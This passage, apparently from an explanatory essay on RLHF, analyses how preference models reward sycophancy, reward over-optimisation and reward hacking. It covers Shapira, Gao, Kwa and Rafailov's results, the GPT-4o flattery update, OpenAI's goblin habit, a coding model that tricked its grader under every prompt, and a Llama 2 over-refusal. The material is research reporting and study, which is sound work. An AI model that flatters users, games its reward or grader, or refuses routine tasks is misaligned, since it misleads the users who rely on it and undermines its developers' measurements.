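The mean gap can predict the wrong direction under strong training, because exponentiation weights the highest scores very heavily. Shapira and colleagues show this with an artificial case, and the Great Wall example can reproduce it if we add back answer D, which scores 3 and corrects the user as warmly as A agrees. If the reference model gives D 1% of the time and B 39% of the time, with A and C unchanged, the mean gap is still 0.89 in favour of agreement.

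| Strength of training | Share of answers agreeing with the user |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| β = 10 | 32% |
| β = 1 | 44% |
| β = 0.5 | 30% |
| β = 0.25 | 1% |

Agreement first rises and then falls almost to zero, although the preference model stays the same. At β = 0.25, exp(r/β) is about 3,000 times as large for D as for A, which more than offsets D's rarity.

The reversal helps the user here, but it could just as easily harm them. If corrections scored higher on average but one unusually charming false answer scored far above them all, a model would look safe after light training but not after strong training. A developer who checks for sycophancy after a short run therefore can't assume that a longer run will continue the trend.

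### Which labels matter

Only mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them, directly compare agreement with correction. Many comparisons in a dataset are instead between two agreeing answers or two corrections, and these help to set the two answers' scores relative to each other.

For each mixed pair, Shapira and colleagues take the logarithm of the odds that labellers choose the agreeing answer. They then average these log-odds over pairs that the reference model would produce. If the Bradley–Terry assumption holds and the preference model has unlimited data, this average equals the mean gap. In the example, the log-odds are 0.5 for A over B and 1.5 for A over C. Four in seven of the reference model's corrections are B and three in seven are C, so the average is again 0.93.

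Labellers can choose agreement in most comparisons even when its average log-odds of winning are negative. Suppose that nine in ten agreeing answers are moderate and beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is grovelling and wins only 1% of the time. Labellers then choose agreement over a correction 54% of the time. But the log-odds are +0.41 for the moderate answers and −4.60 for the grovelling one, and their weighted average is about −0.1, so very light training would make agreement slightly less common.

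This exception holds only when β is above about 10. Below that, the same scores make agreement more common, because exp(r/β) can't fall below zero however badly the grovelling answer scores. That answer soon has little effect, and the moderate answers determine the outcome.

The opposite case is more worrying, because a dataset in which most labels favour the truth can still produce a more sycophantic model. Suppose the moderate agreeing answers win only 40% of the time, and the tenth is so charming that it wins 99%. Labellers now choose the correction in 54% of mixed pairs, yet the average log-odds favour agreement, and training makes agreement more common at every strength. At β = 1, its odds grow more than tenfold.

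Real preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry formula perfectly, and Shapira and colleagues construct four answers for which the average log-odds and the mean gap have opposite signs. They also prove that an average log-odds above 0.33 guarantees a positive mean gap if every mixed pair's probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the preference model's predictions for mixed pairs are wrong by 3 percentage points on average. A value of 0.33 corresponds to labellers choosing the agreeing answer about 58% of the time in a typical pair.

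Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why labellers might favour agreement on average. Labellers may like a supportive answer even when they don't share the belief, or they may share the belief and pick the answer that matches it. The second reason should matter most when people judge answers to their own prompts, so Shapira and colleagues conjecture that such data produce more sycophantic models, though they didn't test this. Chatbot Arena voters, who judge answers to their own prompts, strongly favour agreement, which is consistent with the conjecture but doesn't establish it.

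### Testing the prediction

Shapira and colleagues tested how often preference models' scores favour agreement with the user. They took factual questions and either added a user's mistaken guess or had the user challenge the model's first answer with "Are you sure?". For each prompt, they gave the same model different instructions to generate 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error. Three public preference models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, scored the answers.

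On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. This share was slightly higher when the user challenged the model. It was similar for all three preference models, so greater size didn't help within this range. On the remaining prompts, the correcting answers scored higher on average, and light training should reduce sycophancy. The net effect on a deployed model would depend on which kind of prompt its users send and how large the score gaps are.

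The researchers then split the prompts by whether the mean gap in scores favoured agreement, and ran best-of-N with a different language model. As N grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where the scores had favoured it and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. They also found that one model was more sycophantic after PPO training than before.

The best-of-N result is a limited test because the same preference model measured the gap and then picked the answers. It does show that a gap measured on one model's answers carries over to another's. Shapira and colleagues also didn't control for length or sentiment when measuring the 30% to 40% figure. The instructions may have changed the answers' style as well as their content, for instance by making the agreeing ones more encouraging, so some of the gap may reflect a preference for encouragement.

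*CriticHack* (2026) tested similar predictions on actual training runs, using robots whose reward came from a model that scored camera footage of them. The failure it studied was handling a decoy instead of the right object. Reweighting the untrained robot's attempts by their rewards correctly predicted the outcome in all three arrangements of a stacking task. A different reward, which scored these failures below average, led to a different prediction. Training on that reward improved success without making the failures more common.

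These results make it somewhat more credible that the formulas describe real training, despite several idealisations. The theorems assume that training reaches the exact optimum, and the results about labels assume that the preference model has unlimited comparisons to learn from and the capacity to fit them. The theorems also treat every prompt separately. In a real network all prompts share the same weights, so a habit of agreeing that raises scores on questions of taste can spread to questions of fact, where it may not raise them.

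### From one behaviour to overall quality

The same mathematics explains over-optimisation, in which a higher score stops meaning a better answer. Here g is the true value of the answer instead of agreement. As β falls, the average true value rises while the covariance between true value and score is positive, this time among the current behaviour model's answers, then peaks when that covariance reaches zero and falls once it is negative.

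Suppose that only B helps the Great Wall user, because A is false and people ignore C on account of its tone.

| Strength of training | Average score | Share of answers that help |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35 | 40% |
| β = 2 | 0.51 | 41% |
| β = 1 | 0.64 | 40% |
| β = 0.5 | 0.79 | 32% |
| β = 0.25 | 0.92 | 15% |

At first, training mostly replaces C, which helps. Once the average score passes 0.5, B scores below average, and further training replaces B with A. The average score rises throughout, so a developer who watched only that score would see no sign of trouble.

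### Measuring over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of this pattern. Tracking true quality through a training run takes many human judgements, so they replaced people with a preference model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. Its scores defined true quality, and they used its labels to train smaller preference models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised answers against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model.

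Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gold score's gain followed one curve for best-of-N and another for reinforcement learning:

best-of-N: d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the preference model's size and training data. Both curves rise, peak and fall. The first returns to zero gain at four times the KL divergence of its peak, and the second at about 7.4 times. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

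Larger preference models and more comparisons led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, preference models of every size did little better than chance. A larger behaviour model gained less from training than a smaller one because it started from a higher level, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

A KL penalty didn't improve the gold score that the behaviour model reached at a given distance from its starting point, so it had the same effect as stopping training earlier. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be sensitive to their training settings.

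Random noise in the preference model's scores can't explain the decline in quality. Suppose each score is the response's true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed. Selecting for high scores then selects partly for positive errors, so quality rises more slowly than the score. If quality and error have equal variance, quality rises half as much as the score, but it never falls. Quality did fall in the experiments, so the errors must have been of another kind.

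The gold model made the study affordable, but the curves measure only the gap between a small preference model and a larger one, not any gap between the larger one and people's real interests. A gold model trained on the choices of the labellers who preferred A over B would also score the false answer higher. Its curve could keep rising while the behaviour model agreed with more and more users who were wrong about the Great Wall.

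### When a KL penalty fails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied when a KL penalty can prevent over-optimisation in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They modelled the score as true value plus error and found that the answer depends heavily on how common extreme errors are.

In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose that the chance of a score above t is 1/t³, so that only one answer in a billion scores above 1,000. A behaviour model that gave such answers one time in a thousand would raise its average score by about 1, with a KL divergence of only 0.013. If it instead gave answers scoring above a million one time in a million, its average would rise by as much with a divergence of 0.00003. By giving even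 higher-scoring answers even more rarely, the model can reach any average score with a divergence close to zero, while its other answers stay the same and true quality hardly changes.

This trick doesn't work when extreme values are rarer. Under a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, getting the same gain from answers that score above 10 takes a divergence of about 5, and getting it from answers that score above 100 takes about 50. Kwa and colleagues proved that weakening the penalty makes the average true value rise without limit if error and true value are independent, both have light tails, and the true value has no upper limit.

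They then looked at the tails of two public preference models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Most of the scores looked roughly normal, though one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for text that would exploit the larger model. Giving the best text they found 1% of the time would have raised the average score by only about 0.02, at a divergence of more than 13. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, so it may have missed some extreme scores. On this evidence, heavy tails were not an urgent problem for preference models of that period.

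Gao and colleagues saw quality fall, and Kwa and colleagues' preferred explanation is that the preference model's errors depend on the quality of the answer. They show that even a slight dependence is enough. Suppose that the error averages zero at every level of quality, but only middling answers have any error. The highest scores then all belong to middling answers with large positive errors, because the best answers have no error to raise their scores. Strong enough selection for high scores brings average quality back to where it started, although the preference model is unbiased in the usual sense.

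A blind spot is one form of this dependence. If warmth raises the score and warm answers are more often false, the answers with the largest scoring errors are also the less truthful ones. Limiting the KL divergence can restrict how far training exploits this connection, but cannot remove it.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) addresses the first problem by replacing the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, a related measure that limits the influence of extreme scores. It proves that the average score then can't grow without bound for a broad class of heavy-tailed distributions. The proof concerns only the score, so it gives no protection when bad answers get high scores that look ordinary.

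### Does quality have to fall?

Under the covariance formula, a flaw that the score doesn't measure becomes more common only if it tends to occur with something that raises the score. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports over-optimisation in RLHF, DPO and best-of-N, but the formula doesn't support its general claim that optimisation systematically pushes a model towards flaws that the score doesn't measure.

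*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a more careful account, citing a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues, who found that selecting answers by an imperfect score can have four outcomes. Quality may improve throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the beginning, or fall and then recover. The table with answer D shows how the last can happen. As β fell, corrections first became rarer and then came to dominate. The rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured is common but not inevitable when the preference model is imperfect.

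### Over-optimisation under DPO

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that DPO can also suffer from overoptimization, even though it has no separate preference model to exploit. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, at seven values of β. GPT-4 judged the summaries against those in the dataset.

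With all three methods, weakening the restraint on KL divergence improved the summaries up to a point and then made them worse. When the restraint was weak, most models peaked after only a quarter of a pass through the data. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest was more robust, and IPO was less prone to deterioration than the other two methods. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these results when win rates replaced gold scores, although a simple quadratic in d fitted about as well.

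For DPO and SLiC, the quality of the summaries had almost no relationship to the usual warning signs, which are the training loss and how accurately the implicit reward ranks comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues blame the weakness in DPO's loss described earlier, which lets a model drift towards answers that nobody compared.

Length was the easiest feature to exploit. It explained more of the implicit reward in the smaller models than in the larger ones, which suggests that a model with little capacity relies on the simplest pattern in the labels. Correcting for length changed the trade-off but didn't prevent over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

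### How far the comparisons can take a model

Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no clear rule for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If a preference model learns from M comparisons and the behaviour model may move by a KL divergence of at most K, the best achievable gain in true quality is roughly proportional to

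√( min( ln M, K ) )

For small K, the formula gives the same square-root growth found in earlier studies. Once K exceeds about ln M, where M is the number of comparisons, the labels contain too little information to guide the model further, and more optimisation risks exploiting errors. Developers should therefore let K grow with ln M. Labelling has steeply diminishing returns, since going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles ln M but raises the achievable gain by only about 41%.

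The proof drastically simplifies the problem by treating answers as having independent, normally distributed values. To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained preference models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 of its choices. They picked the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest preference model, the square-root rule explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so that experiment couldn't clearly distinguish the two, but the square root had a clearer advantage with the larger preference models. The pattern also held when the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels.

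The study measured best-of-N and a reweighting of sampled answers that imitates the ideal behaviour model. Aouad and colleagues haven't yet tested the rule with human labels or by training a behaviour model. Their gold model omits the same gap as the 2022 gold model. More comparisons from labellers who prefer warm but false answers would let a behaviour model move further in the wrong direction from its starting point.

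## Two cases from deployed chatbots

In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI traced two unwanted habits in ChatGPT to the rewards used in training. An update in April 2025 caused GPT-4o, then the default model, to flatter users and agree with them too readily. Later models developed a habit of mentioning goblins. The amplification theorem predicts such habits when a reward favours them, but OpenAI has published much more evidence about the rewards linked to the goblin habit than about those linked to GPT-4o's flattery.

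### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. On 27 April, staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. The next day they began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

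ChatGPT's models learn from several reward signals at once, including signals for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

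A reward signal can lose influence without changing at all. Suppose that the primary reward scores B, the polite correction, 1 point above A, the warm falsehood, while a thumbs signal scores A 2 points above B. Leaving out C and keeping β at 0.5, the ideal behaviour model would respond like this:

| Weight on the thumbs signal | A's total score minus B's | Share of answers that are A |
|---|---|---|
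| 0 | −1.0 | 9% |
| 0.3 | −0.4 | 25% |
| 0.6 | +0.2 | 53% |

At a weight of 0.3, the correction still has the higher combined score, but the false answer is almost three times as common as before. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI hasn't published its weights.

OpenAI gives little evidence for this explanation. It states that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses", which fits the experiments on labellers' preference for agreement, but it gives no figures from the thumbs data. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that OpenAI's own teams blamed the weight given to exchanges that users had liked. Neither account mentions retraining the model without the new signal, which would have tested the explanation directly.

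Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, and that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had complained about "the last couple of" updates. If the thumbs signal was new in April, it could have made the problem worse but not started it. But OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account of the episode, describes thumbs feedback as a regular part of its training, so earlier versions may have learned from it in some other way.

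### Why testing didn't stop the release

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The company also ran A/B tests, in which a small share of users received the new version. These users seemed to like it, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that they were more likely to come back every day.

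The A/B tests were a poor check on this change. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback among the measures it uses in such tests, along with side-by-side preferences and usage. A model trained to earn more thumbs-ups should receive more of them in a test, whether or not its answers have improved. In its first account, OpenAI also concedes that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. For example, a user can give a thumbs-up to an answer that praises their business plan long before the plan fails.

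Some expert testers did notice that the model felt "slightly off", but the two accounts differ on how specific the warning was. According to OpenAI, testers were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on tests. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users and set up a chat channel to discuss its sycophancy. Either way, OpenAI gave more weight to favourable numbers than to a few people's impressions, which it later called the wrong decision.

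When training GPT-5, released that August, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that, in early tests on real traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common than with the latest GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. This drop doesn't confirm the diagnosis of the April update, because GPT-5 also differed from GPT-4o in many other ways.

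### A better-documented case of user approval

Meta has published the kind of measurements that are missing for GPT-4o. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict whether a user of Meta's chatbot would react to a message with a heart. The model learned from yes-or-no reactions to single messages, whereas a preference model learns from comparisons. They then used its scores, along with scores for helpfulness and safety, to train the chatbot.

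In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, because people often used one to close a conversation. The scoring model learned to favour farewells. The team then trained three versions of the chatbot with different weights on the heart score and tested each on at least a million prompts from real users:

| Weight on the heart score | Change in rate of hearts | Answers containing "bye" |
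|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

At the highest weight, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye in every turn of a conversation. The researchers saw no such repetition at the lower weight, although that weight already produced more than half of the increase in "bye". The heart score was also a poor measure of whether an answer was factual, so a false but more cheerful answer about the Great Wall could well score higher than a true one.

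Han and colleagues traced one habit from users' reactions, through the scores, to the chatbot's answers. Their results make OpenAI's explanation more plausible, but they studied a different company's model and a different button.

### The goblins

The first clear sign of the goblins came in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The increases didn't seem alarming at the time.

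After a larger increase with GPT-5.4, the company found that the mentions were concentrated among users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so the word appeared about 78 times as often per response as it did elsewhere. This alone didn't show that the rewards were responsible, because the personality's system prompt asked for playful language, which might have been enough to explain the mentions.

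OpenAI then compared the scores of answers that the model had written for the same task during reinforcement learning, with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets examined, a reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score answers with either word higher. This comparison comes close to directly measuring the mean gap in score between answers with and without the habit.

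The figure counts datasets, so it doesn't show how large the gaps were. It also doesn't show that the reward responded to the words themselves. Answers that mention goblins may be more playful throughout, and a reward for playfulness would favour them. Training would reinforce the word in either case. Replacing "goblin" with a plainer word and scoring the answer again would distinguish the two explanations, but OpenAI reports no such test.

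The habit also spread beyond the Nerdy personality. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but as mentions increased with that prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. The habit could spread this way and still remain heavily concentrated in Nerdy answers. For example, mentions could double from 10% to 20% of Nerdy answers and from 0.1% to 0.2% of other answers.

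### Why removing the reward came too late

Developers often fine-tune models on answers that earlier models wrote, which gives a habit a second way to spread. A reward makes goblins more common in the model's answers, some of those answers become demonstrations, and fine-tuning on them makes goblins more common still. The cycle can then repeat without any further reward for goblins.

OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the same tic. The data therefore contained the kind of examples the loop requires, but the loop remains an inference because OpenAI doesn't report how much they contributed.

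OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblins became less common in GPT-5.4's answers. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training by then. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* quotes the voting service Arena confirming that it had seen the creature words in its own traffic.

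As a stopgap, OpenAI instructed Codex, its coding tool, not to talk about goblins and other creatures unless it is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" (quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*). GPT-5.5 is good evidence that the habit no longer depended on the Nerdy prompt, but it can't show whether the habit had spread during reinforcement learning, through the reused answers, or both.

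### How far a rewarded habit spreads

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the goblin case in a controlled experiment. They fine-tuned small open models on demonstrations that mentioned goblins, always with the same system prompt, and then tested the models with that prompt and with others. Models trained with a persona prompt mentioned goblins in 63.8% of answers with that prompt and 0.4% of answers with other prompts.

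The result changed when the models had already learned the habit with no system prompt. That first stage alone brought mentions under other prompts to 46.4%, and adding the same persona training raised them to 68.0%. The persona training thus added more than 20 percentage points outside its own setting, where before it had added almost nothing.

Zhao and colleagues propose that a model has a default persona that influences its behaviour under every prompt. On this account, the effects of training spread widely if it alters the default, but stay local if it happens under a very different persona. In support, they found that the habit spread less the more a prompt's effect on the model's internal activity differed from the default. The correlation was 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in another.

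The 0.4% figure may still be consistent with OpenAI's finding that goblins spread in nearly equal proportion, because 0.4% may be a large relative increase for a word that models almost never use. OpenAI's models had also been through far more training beforehand, some of it probably on answers that already contained goblins, and OpenAI used rewards, whereas this experiment used demonstrations.

Rewarded habits can spread much further. In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues used reinforcement learning on coding tasks with a grader that the model could trick. They trained with one system prompt, but the model tricked the grader in 42% to 55% of its answers under each of the four prompts they tested, including one that told it not to. An explicit penalty may help contain a habit. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) reports that a behaviour barely spread to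 ordinary prompts when it was rewarded in one setting and penalised outside it. OpenAI's account mentions no penalty for goblins outside the Nerdy personality.

A tendency to agree may generalise more easily than a tendency to use certain words. Zhao and colleagues also trained models on examples that praised users for correctly finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. When users later gave wrong answers, the models confirmed them 67.1% of the time with the training prompt and 46.1% of the time with other prompts. Some of this tendency may have existed before training. Every user in the training examples had been right, though, so the result still supports the suggestion that rewarding agreement with correct claims can teach a model to agree with false ones.

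The GPT-4o update offers little evidence on this point. Users can press the thumbs buttons in any kind of conversation, so there is no clear boundary between the settings where the signal applied and those where it didn't.

### What OpenAI measured

| Step | GPT-4o update | Goblins |
|---|---|---|
| Why the signal favoured the behaviour | Inferred from the general tendency of user feedback | Not explained |
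| Whether the scores favoured it | No figures published | Measured in the audit |
| Whether it grew during training | No figures published | Measured with and without the Nerdy prompt |
| Whether it appeared in use | Observed, but no rate published | Measured |
| How much this signal contributed | Inferred | Inferred |

The difference is partly practical, because a program can count mentions of goblins, but detecting sycophancy means judging whether the user was wrong and whether the praise was deserved. The goblin habit was also less harmful, even though it was better measured. A stray mention of a goblin is usually only irritating, whereas a model that endorses a bad decision can hurt the person making it.

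The source of each reward also affected who could notice the problem. Users' approval shaped both GPT-4o's training and the trials that cleared it for release, so the trials were likely to miss the same problems as the reward. The Nerdy reward was internal and users had not asked for goblins, so complaints from users and employees could expose the habit, although finding the cause took months.

Outsiders can't tell whether either signal came from a preference model trained on comparisons. A thumbs-up is a reaction to a single answer, so OpenAI may have trained a model to predict reactions, as Meta did, or it may have paired liked answers with disliked ones. The Nerdy reward could have been a preference model, a language model following written grading instructions, or something else. The behaviour model would have learned from the scores in much the same way in each case, but the source of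 the mistake would differ, and so would the remedy. A preference model might need new comparisons, while a grader with badly worded instructions might only need them rewritten.

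## Finding and correcting blind spots

Developers would rather find a blind spot when testing the preference model than after releasing the chatbot, which is when OpenAI first noticed the goblins. They usually test the model on a benchmark, a fixed set of answers whose quality someone has already judged. The benchmark result is how often the preference model gives the better answer the higher score.

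### What the benchmarks test

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests preference models on 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them from previously unpublished real conversations. Most prompts come with one good answer and three bad ones, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time. Five parts of the test cover factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and following precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u". The sixth asks questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and a model should score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring one of the right ones. The best model in the paper averaged 84.1%, with 84.6% on factual accuracy but only 66.3% on precise instructions.

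The factual questions are most like the Great Wall example. Two language models labelled each answer, and the researchers used only the answers on which both agreed. They spot-checked the results, but a misconception that both models shared could still have entered the test as a correct answer.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces a two-part benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations. The first part contains 16,038 votes by Chatbot Arena users. The second contains 2,555 prompts with 32 answers each, and a program has marked every answer as correct or incorrect. This second part can reveal over-optimisation without any training. The preference model picks the best of K answers, and the researchers check whether its pick is correct as K rises from 1 to 32. On programming problems, many preference models made worse picks as K grew.

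In 2024 the best dedicated preference model predicted 66.6% of the votes. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tried newer language models as judges, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, predicted 69.8%. Progress may be slow partly because the votes are inconsistent.

RMGAP, by Zhou and Li, tests whether a preference model takes account of what the user asked for. Each of its 1,097 items has four answers in different styles, such as a terse legal definition of armed robbery and a chatty explanation for teenagers. Each answer has its own prompt, written to suit it, so the best answer changes with the prompt. Across 24 preference models, the highest accuracy was 70.0% on pairs and 49.3% when picking the best of four. Language models wrote all the answers and the tailored prompts, so real users' requests might give different results.

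### From benchmark scores to behaviour

A benchmark is useful to developers if its scores predict how good the behaviour model will be. The evidence varies with how developers use the preference model:

| Test | How researchers used the preference models | Link between test score and result |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16, with 113 preference models | Correlation of 0.87 |
| RewardBench 2 | PPO, with 17 preference models | Weak |
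| Preference Proxy Evaluations | DPO on their labels, with nine preference models | Correlation of 0.77 |
| The original RewardBench | The same nine | Negative |
| RMGAP | Not tested | Unknown |

In the PPO experiment, Malik and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter behaviour model with each preference model. Before PPO, its average score over nine tasks was 54.1. Preference models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 raised it to about the same level, close to the 60.3 that DPO had achieved. Others with high benchmark scores produced much worse results because they came from a different base model than the behaviour model or had been trained on different prompts. The researchers therefore advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring preference model to their own base model instead of downloading the preference model itself.

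Frick and colleagues used human votes to test nine preference models. Each preference model labelled a behaviour model's own answers to 8,000 prompts, and the team ran DPO on each set of labels. Chatbot Arena users then cast 12,190 votes on the resulting models without knowing which was which. Four of the nine trained models scored slightly below the model they had started from, though within the margin of error. One of these four was trained on labels from the largest preference model, which has 340 billion parameters.

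A preference model's accuracy in its weakest categories predicted the votes better than its average accuracy did, which makes sense if training exploits any weakness. But with only nine models, the observed correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95, and the team chose the best measure after comparing many. The test votes and the final votes also came from the same website, so a preference model that had learned voters' fondness for agreement could do well on both. When the researchers adjusted the final votes for style, the measures based on human votes predicted them slightly less well, while the correctness measures predicted them as well as before.

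*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its scores correlate much more closely with best-of-N and PPO results than other benchmarks' scores do. It tests whether preference models can match answers to individual users, so its findings may apply less to a single model that serves everyone.

### Objective mismatch

In *The Alignment Ceiling*, Lambert and Calandra call the underlying problem objective mismatch. Developers train the preference model to agree with labels, train the behaviour model to earn high scores, and evaluate the result by other means, such as exams or user votes. Success at one stage doesn't guarantee success at the next. The term comes from robotics and control, where a system may predict its surroundings accurately on average but badly in the situations its task depends on.

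"The Alignment Ceiling" (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) traces the mismatch between what models are trained to do and what developers want from them to three habits: engineers assume that a model is improving as long as its score rises, evaluations cover only part of what users do, and developers assume that if a model is trained to predict people's choices, its score is suitable to maximise. One of the paper's examples is a Llama 2 chat model that refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, a routine computing task. A preference model that rewards refusals of violent requests could encourage this mistake while ranking nearly all its test pairs correctly.

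Behaviour models trained with similarly accurate preference models can perform very differently, as Yang and colleagues found in an experiment. They trained two preference models on mathematical solutions, one with the standard method and one with InfoRM, a method that tries to filter out irrelevant information. On new pairs, the standard model was 67.9% accurate and the InfoRM model 66.1%. The behaviour model solved 66.9% of the problems before PPO. After PPO, it solved 67.8% when trained with the standard preference model and 48.0% when trained with the InfoRM model.

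*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a similar problem, in which a preference model with 7 billion parameters led the behaviour model to write longer and longer answers, while one with 72 billion kept their length stable. RewardBench scores generally rose with quality, but a preference model with a higher score didn't reliably produce a better chat model. Accuracy also doesn't measure reward variance, the spread of scores that training learns from.

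### Tests that need no preference labels

Developers can find a blind spot more directly by changing one feature of an answer and comparing the scores. Suppose they rewrite A, the warm falsehood, as D, which corrects the user just as warmly. The score rises from 1 to 3 if truth adds 2, stays at 1 if truth adds nothing, and falls if the preference model penalises truth. Scoring D distinguishes these possibilities, which even a million labels on A, B and C could not do.

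The edit has to leave everything else unchanged, which is hard when a language model does the rewriting (hence the paired rewrites that Bharadwaj and colleagues used). Someone also has to suspect the feature in advance. (Scoring the whole vocabulary needs no such suspicion, but it is exhaustive only for one-word answers.)

Developers can also compare scores within the training run. They take the answers that the behaviour model wrote to a prompt, separate those with a suspect trait from those without it, and compare their average scores. In the batch of A, B, B and C from the earlier training step, the agreeing answer scored 1 and the correcting ones averaged 0.17. OpenAI's goblin audit worked this way. The method covers exactly the answers that training is about to reinforce, and developers only have to identify which answers have the trait, without judging which are better.

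Comparing answers to the same prompt is important because the overall level of a prompt's scores is arbitrary. Shapira and colleagues therefore centred the scores within each prompt. They compared the highest scores in each group as well as the averages, because strong training depends on rare high scores.

A gap between the groups doesn't show that agreement caused it, since agreeing answers may also be longer or more cheerful. Comparing samples is a good way to notice a problem before editing them to find its cause.

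### Combining several preference models

If preference models make different mistakes, combining their scores should cancel some of them out. Developers train several on the same comparisons, with different random starting points or base models, and use the average or the lowest score. The three preference models from the earlier discussion of warmth and truth show what this can achieve:

| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Lowest |
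|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (warm, false) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B (polite, true) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| D (warm, true) | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Averaging correctly puts D first. Taking the lowest score protects against an answer that one model greatly overrates, but here it penalises D because the models disagree about it. Neither method changes A's lead over B, an error that all three models learned from the same labellers. Adding a hundred more models wouldn't remove it. Models built on the same base model can also share biases it acquired in pretraining. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in 2023 that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

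The gains in accuracy are modest too. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) compared an ensemble with a single preference model on four tests, using two base models and two amounts of data. The ensemble was more accurate in 14 of the 16 comparisons. Its largest gain was 3.4 percentage points and its largest loss was 2.5. Training and running several large models also multiplies the computation required.

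### Separating causes from what accompanies them

Two methods from 2026 try to stop a preference model from relying on incidental features without naming those features in advance.

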